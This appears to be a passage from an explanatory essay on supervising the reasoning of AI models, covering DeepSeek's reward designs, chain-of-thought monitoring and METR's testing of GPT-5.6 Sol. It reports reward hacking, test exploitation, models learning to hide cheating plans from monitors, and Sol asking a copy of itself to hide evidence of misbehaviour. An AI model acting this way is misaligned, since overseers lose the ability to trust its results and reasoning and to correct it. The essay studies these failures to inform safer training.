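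If the loss in performance is large, developers will be under pressure to train the whole system on its results. Ought suggested that an advanced process-based system might resist this by itself. One component would propose changes, and another would reject any that improved a metric but made the components' roles less clear. The people running the system would still have to keep the second component, even though removing it would raise their scores.

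## What developers report from training frontier models

Companies that train the largest models rarely publish controlled comparisons, but some describe which methods they tried and which they abandoned. Their reports show which methods still worked at a scale few other researchers can afford.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. It trained one of them, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers, which it checked against the known answer or, for code, by running tests. The model also got a reward for writing its reasoning between a pair of markers, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

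DeepSeek used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although it got no separate reward for doing so. DeepSeek did not constrain how the model reasoned because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit it.

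DeepSeek also tried a process reward model (PRM), and gives three reasons for dropping it. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A chain of thought with 20,000 tokens may contain guesses, checks and fresh starts with no clear boundaries between them, unlike the separate lines of a solution to a school problem. Second, it is hard to tell whether a given step is right, because models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Third, the policy learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates the whole training process.

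Several experiments with step graders, such as VeriGate's, ran into this last problem. But DeepSeek's claim that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" is stronger than its evidence. DeepSeek gives no measurements in its account of the failed attempt, and says the failure doesn't show that the method can't work. Liu and colleagues later got a small gain by using a PRM just to locate the first mistake in wrong solutions. DeepSeek did find PRMs good at choosing among finished answers, as OpenAI had in 2023. It dropped them because their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation.

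For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also avoided learned models that grade only the final result, again because of reward hacking. So its objection applies to any grader a policy can learn to fool, whether the grader scores steps or results. A fixed rule that compares two numbers is much harder to fool.

DeepSeek also tried, without success, the kind of search that had worked for AlphaGo. It divided answers into parts, searched through possible continuations, and trained a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer. Text offers far more continuations than chess does, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could try from each point, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to guide the search, which is consistent with Sutton and Barto's warning about estimating values.

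DeepSeek acknowledges that training on final answers also has a limit. It found two kinds of check that resisted reward hacking, fixed rules and a language model that compares a short answer with the correct one, but neither works well for essays or other open-ended writing. For such requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was more helpful. It used this model only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. This fits Ought's claim that outcome supervision favours tasks with quick, clear results.

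In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 32 billion or more parameters improved meaningfully on AIME, but models with 7 and 16 billion did not. Some newer small models do learn from final answers, including Liu and colleagues' model with 4 billion parameters. Even so, comparisons on small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning later in 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that models trained on final answers could by then solve nearly all the problems in competitions that ask for a number, but still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. A right answer can follow from a wrong argument, as in DeepMind's face-mask problem, and a proof problem may have no final answer to check.

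Shao and colleagues trained a language model, the verifier, to read a whole proof and score it against a written rubric. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The verifier received more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

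Under this reward, the verifier could get full marks on a proof that deserved 0 by giving it 0 and describing an error that wasn't there. Training on the score alone is outcome supervision of the verifier, so it too could get the right answer by wrong reasoning. To prevent this, mathematicians graded the verifier's explanations, and the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark for explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. But the meta-verifier gave these marks and also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write explanations that the meta-verifier marks highly, whether or not they are correct.

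The model that writes proofs trained against the verifier. It also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the self-assessment's score).

The self-assessment scores well if it predicts the verifier's score and describes real problems. These are the rewards in four simple cases:

| Verifier's view of the proof | Model's view of its own proof | Reward |
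|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, for the right reasons | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

With this training, a model that can't prove a theorem earns more reward by admitting it than by claiming that a flawed proof is correct. Before the training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. But if the verifier misses an error, the model still gets the full reward for a bad proof and for declaring it correct.

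As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier had to improve too. The researchers had it analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. If enough of the reports held up, the proof got a low score. If none did, it got the top score of 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts'.

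Repeated analysis helps catch errors that the verifier finds only occasionally. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). As with voting on steps, repetition doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. A proof with only that kind of flaw gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to score such proofs as correct.

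Mathematicians marked the final model's proofs in three competitions:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then repeatedly kept the best 64 proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 analyses.

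Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but their own verifier marked the results. The mathematicians' marks are better evidence because the model had been trained to score well with that verifier. The comparisons don't include a version of the same model trained only on final answers, so they can't show how much the proof grader contributed.

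In this training, the verifier grades the reasoning, as in process supervision, but it gives each proof a single score that doesn't show which lines gained or lost marks. Unlike the people who labelled steps in the earlier experiments, it has no reference solution or final answer. It uses the problem, the proof and the rubric, so its position is closer to that of someone who supervises a task without seeing the result. Mathematics is still a favourable case because a proof's validity depends only on what is on the page, unlike the quality of a thirty-year plan, which also depends on what happens after someone approves it.

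### Rewarding the chain of thought

Unlike a proof, a chain of thought isn't the product the user asked for, and grading it has a disadvantage that grading a proof doesn't.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of harmful behaviour. A developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. In reinforcement learning, the reward for the final result usually shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may reveal things the model learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a monitor caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

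It may seem natural to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Suppose that a coding agent which works honestly passes the tests 30% of the time, while one that edits the test file always passes. These are the average rewards with made-up penalties of 0.8:

| | Works honestly | Cheats and writes down the plan | Cheats without writing down the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
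| Penalty for the written plan | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for editing the tests | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Penalizing the text leaves cheating as the best strategy and teaches the model not to mention it, so the monitor has nothing to find. The penalty on summaries in MONA's loan experiment failed in a similar way. Penalizing the cheating itself makes honest work the best strategy, and the model then gains nothing by hiding its plan.

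Penalising actions works only if the grader detects them. If it detects half of the edits, cheating earns 0.6 on average, again more than honest work. A developer could try to catch the rest by reading the chain of thought and penalising the edits it reveals. But a model that writes down its plan is then more likely to be penalised, so this also teaches it to keep the plan out of the text.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's reasoning and should instead penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This approach supervises the model's actions and leaves its reasoning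 alone so that monitors can use it.

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward for R1 considered only the final part of the response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety reward also covered the reasoning, which gave the model an incentive to keep anything that looked harmful out of it. Because R1-Zero had sometimes mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. The language reward seems less likely than the safety reward to make a model hide bad intentions, since a model can still describe a plan to cheat in one language.

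Even developers who want to keep graders away from the reasoning can fail. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, collects several cases that Anthropic had disclosed about its Claude models. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after that earlier error. The 8% figure is the share of chains of thought that a grader could have influenced, and it doesn't measure how much the text changed.

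Training still affects a model's reasoning when that reasoning is hidden from graders. It makes any reasoning that leads to a high final reward more likely, and *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalties on a model's output can change its reasoning too.

This pressure may not have done much damage so far. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor, though this overall result could hide a decline on some tasks, especially those that need little written reasoning. It also found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A small model that thinks for a long time can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and its reasoning reveals more, but it uses more computation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks on how well monitors work during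 training and before release, and OpenAI now includes such results in its models' system cards.

The conflict applies mainly to process supervision of the reasoning text. A developer could train a system in Karnofsky's way, judging only the actions it proposes, and still monitor its chain of thought. But a developer who leaves long reasoning ungraded gives up some of the control that Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted, and relies on the text to keep reflecting what the model is doing.

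### Cheating on long tasks

If training on results teaches models to exploit the way people measure results, longer tasks should give them more chances to do so. Models now attempt much longer tasks than they did a few years ago. A common measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2023, GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes.

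In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts:

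| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. Transformer points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

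METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The second trick resembles what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, because the early submission helps the model only if it uses the information later. Training with a one-step horizon could prevent a model from learning such a trick, provided the overseer does not approve of the early submission. Extracting the source code might fit inside a single step, where a short horizon gives no protection.

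If METR had checked only whether each attempt passed, it would have counted these as successes, and a training program with the same check would reward them. Checking only final results can mislead even in coding, where results are usually clearer than in most other work.

METR's evaluation of Sol doesn't show that training on results caused the cheating. METR didn't test a version of Sol trained another way, and it notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. Rewards for checkable results are standard among frontier developers, so they alone are unlikely to explain why Sol cheated more than the others. Sol's other training, its abilities or the details of its reward could account for the difference.

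OpenAI also saw new problems when its own staff used a model for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that persistence helps a model solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed some of these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access. A supervisor who judges one step at a time could miss a plan whose steps each look harmless, but monitoring the whole attempt can reveal it. These failures, too, could have come from many parts of the training.

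METR found Sol's openness somewhat reassuring. METR had observed cheating, and OpenAI had told it about internal incidents, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that if monitoring catches problems like these, it would probably also catch more dangerous ones, and it credits OpenAI partly for not training against the chain of thought. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point with their comparison to a weak antibiotic.

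METR based its judgement of OpenAI's practices partly on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### How far ahead developers train

Both DeepSeek reports describe training with GRPO, so R1's optimisation horizon covers the whole chain of thought, up to tens of thousands of tokens.

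DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to the short horizon that Ought proposed. On hard problems, it writes a proof, assesses it, then starts a new response to try to fix the problems it found. In one test, it made up to eight attempts in a row. But the reward that Shao and colleagues describe covers one proof and its self-assessment, and doesn't pass credit back from a later attempt to an earlier one. If each response is one step, the model trained with a one-step horizon and then worked over several steps.

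The researchers don't present this as a protection against reward hacking. Mathematics is also well suited to short horizons, because a verifier can judge each attempt separately and a list of the attempt's errors is usually a good guide to what to do next. Such a list would be much less useful in Byrnes's aeroplane project.

MONA's designers advised against using it on the systems of 2025. The measures in OpenAI's guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, include cleaning up training data, penalising exploits, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and improving containment and monitoring. None of these shortens the optimisation horizon, as MONA does. They are meant to make the scoring of results harder to game and to catch models that game it anyway.
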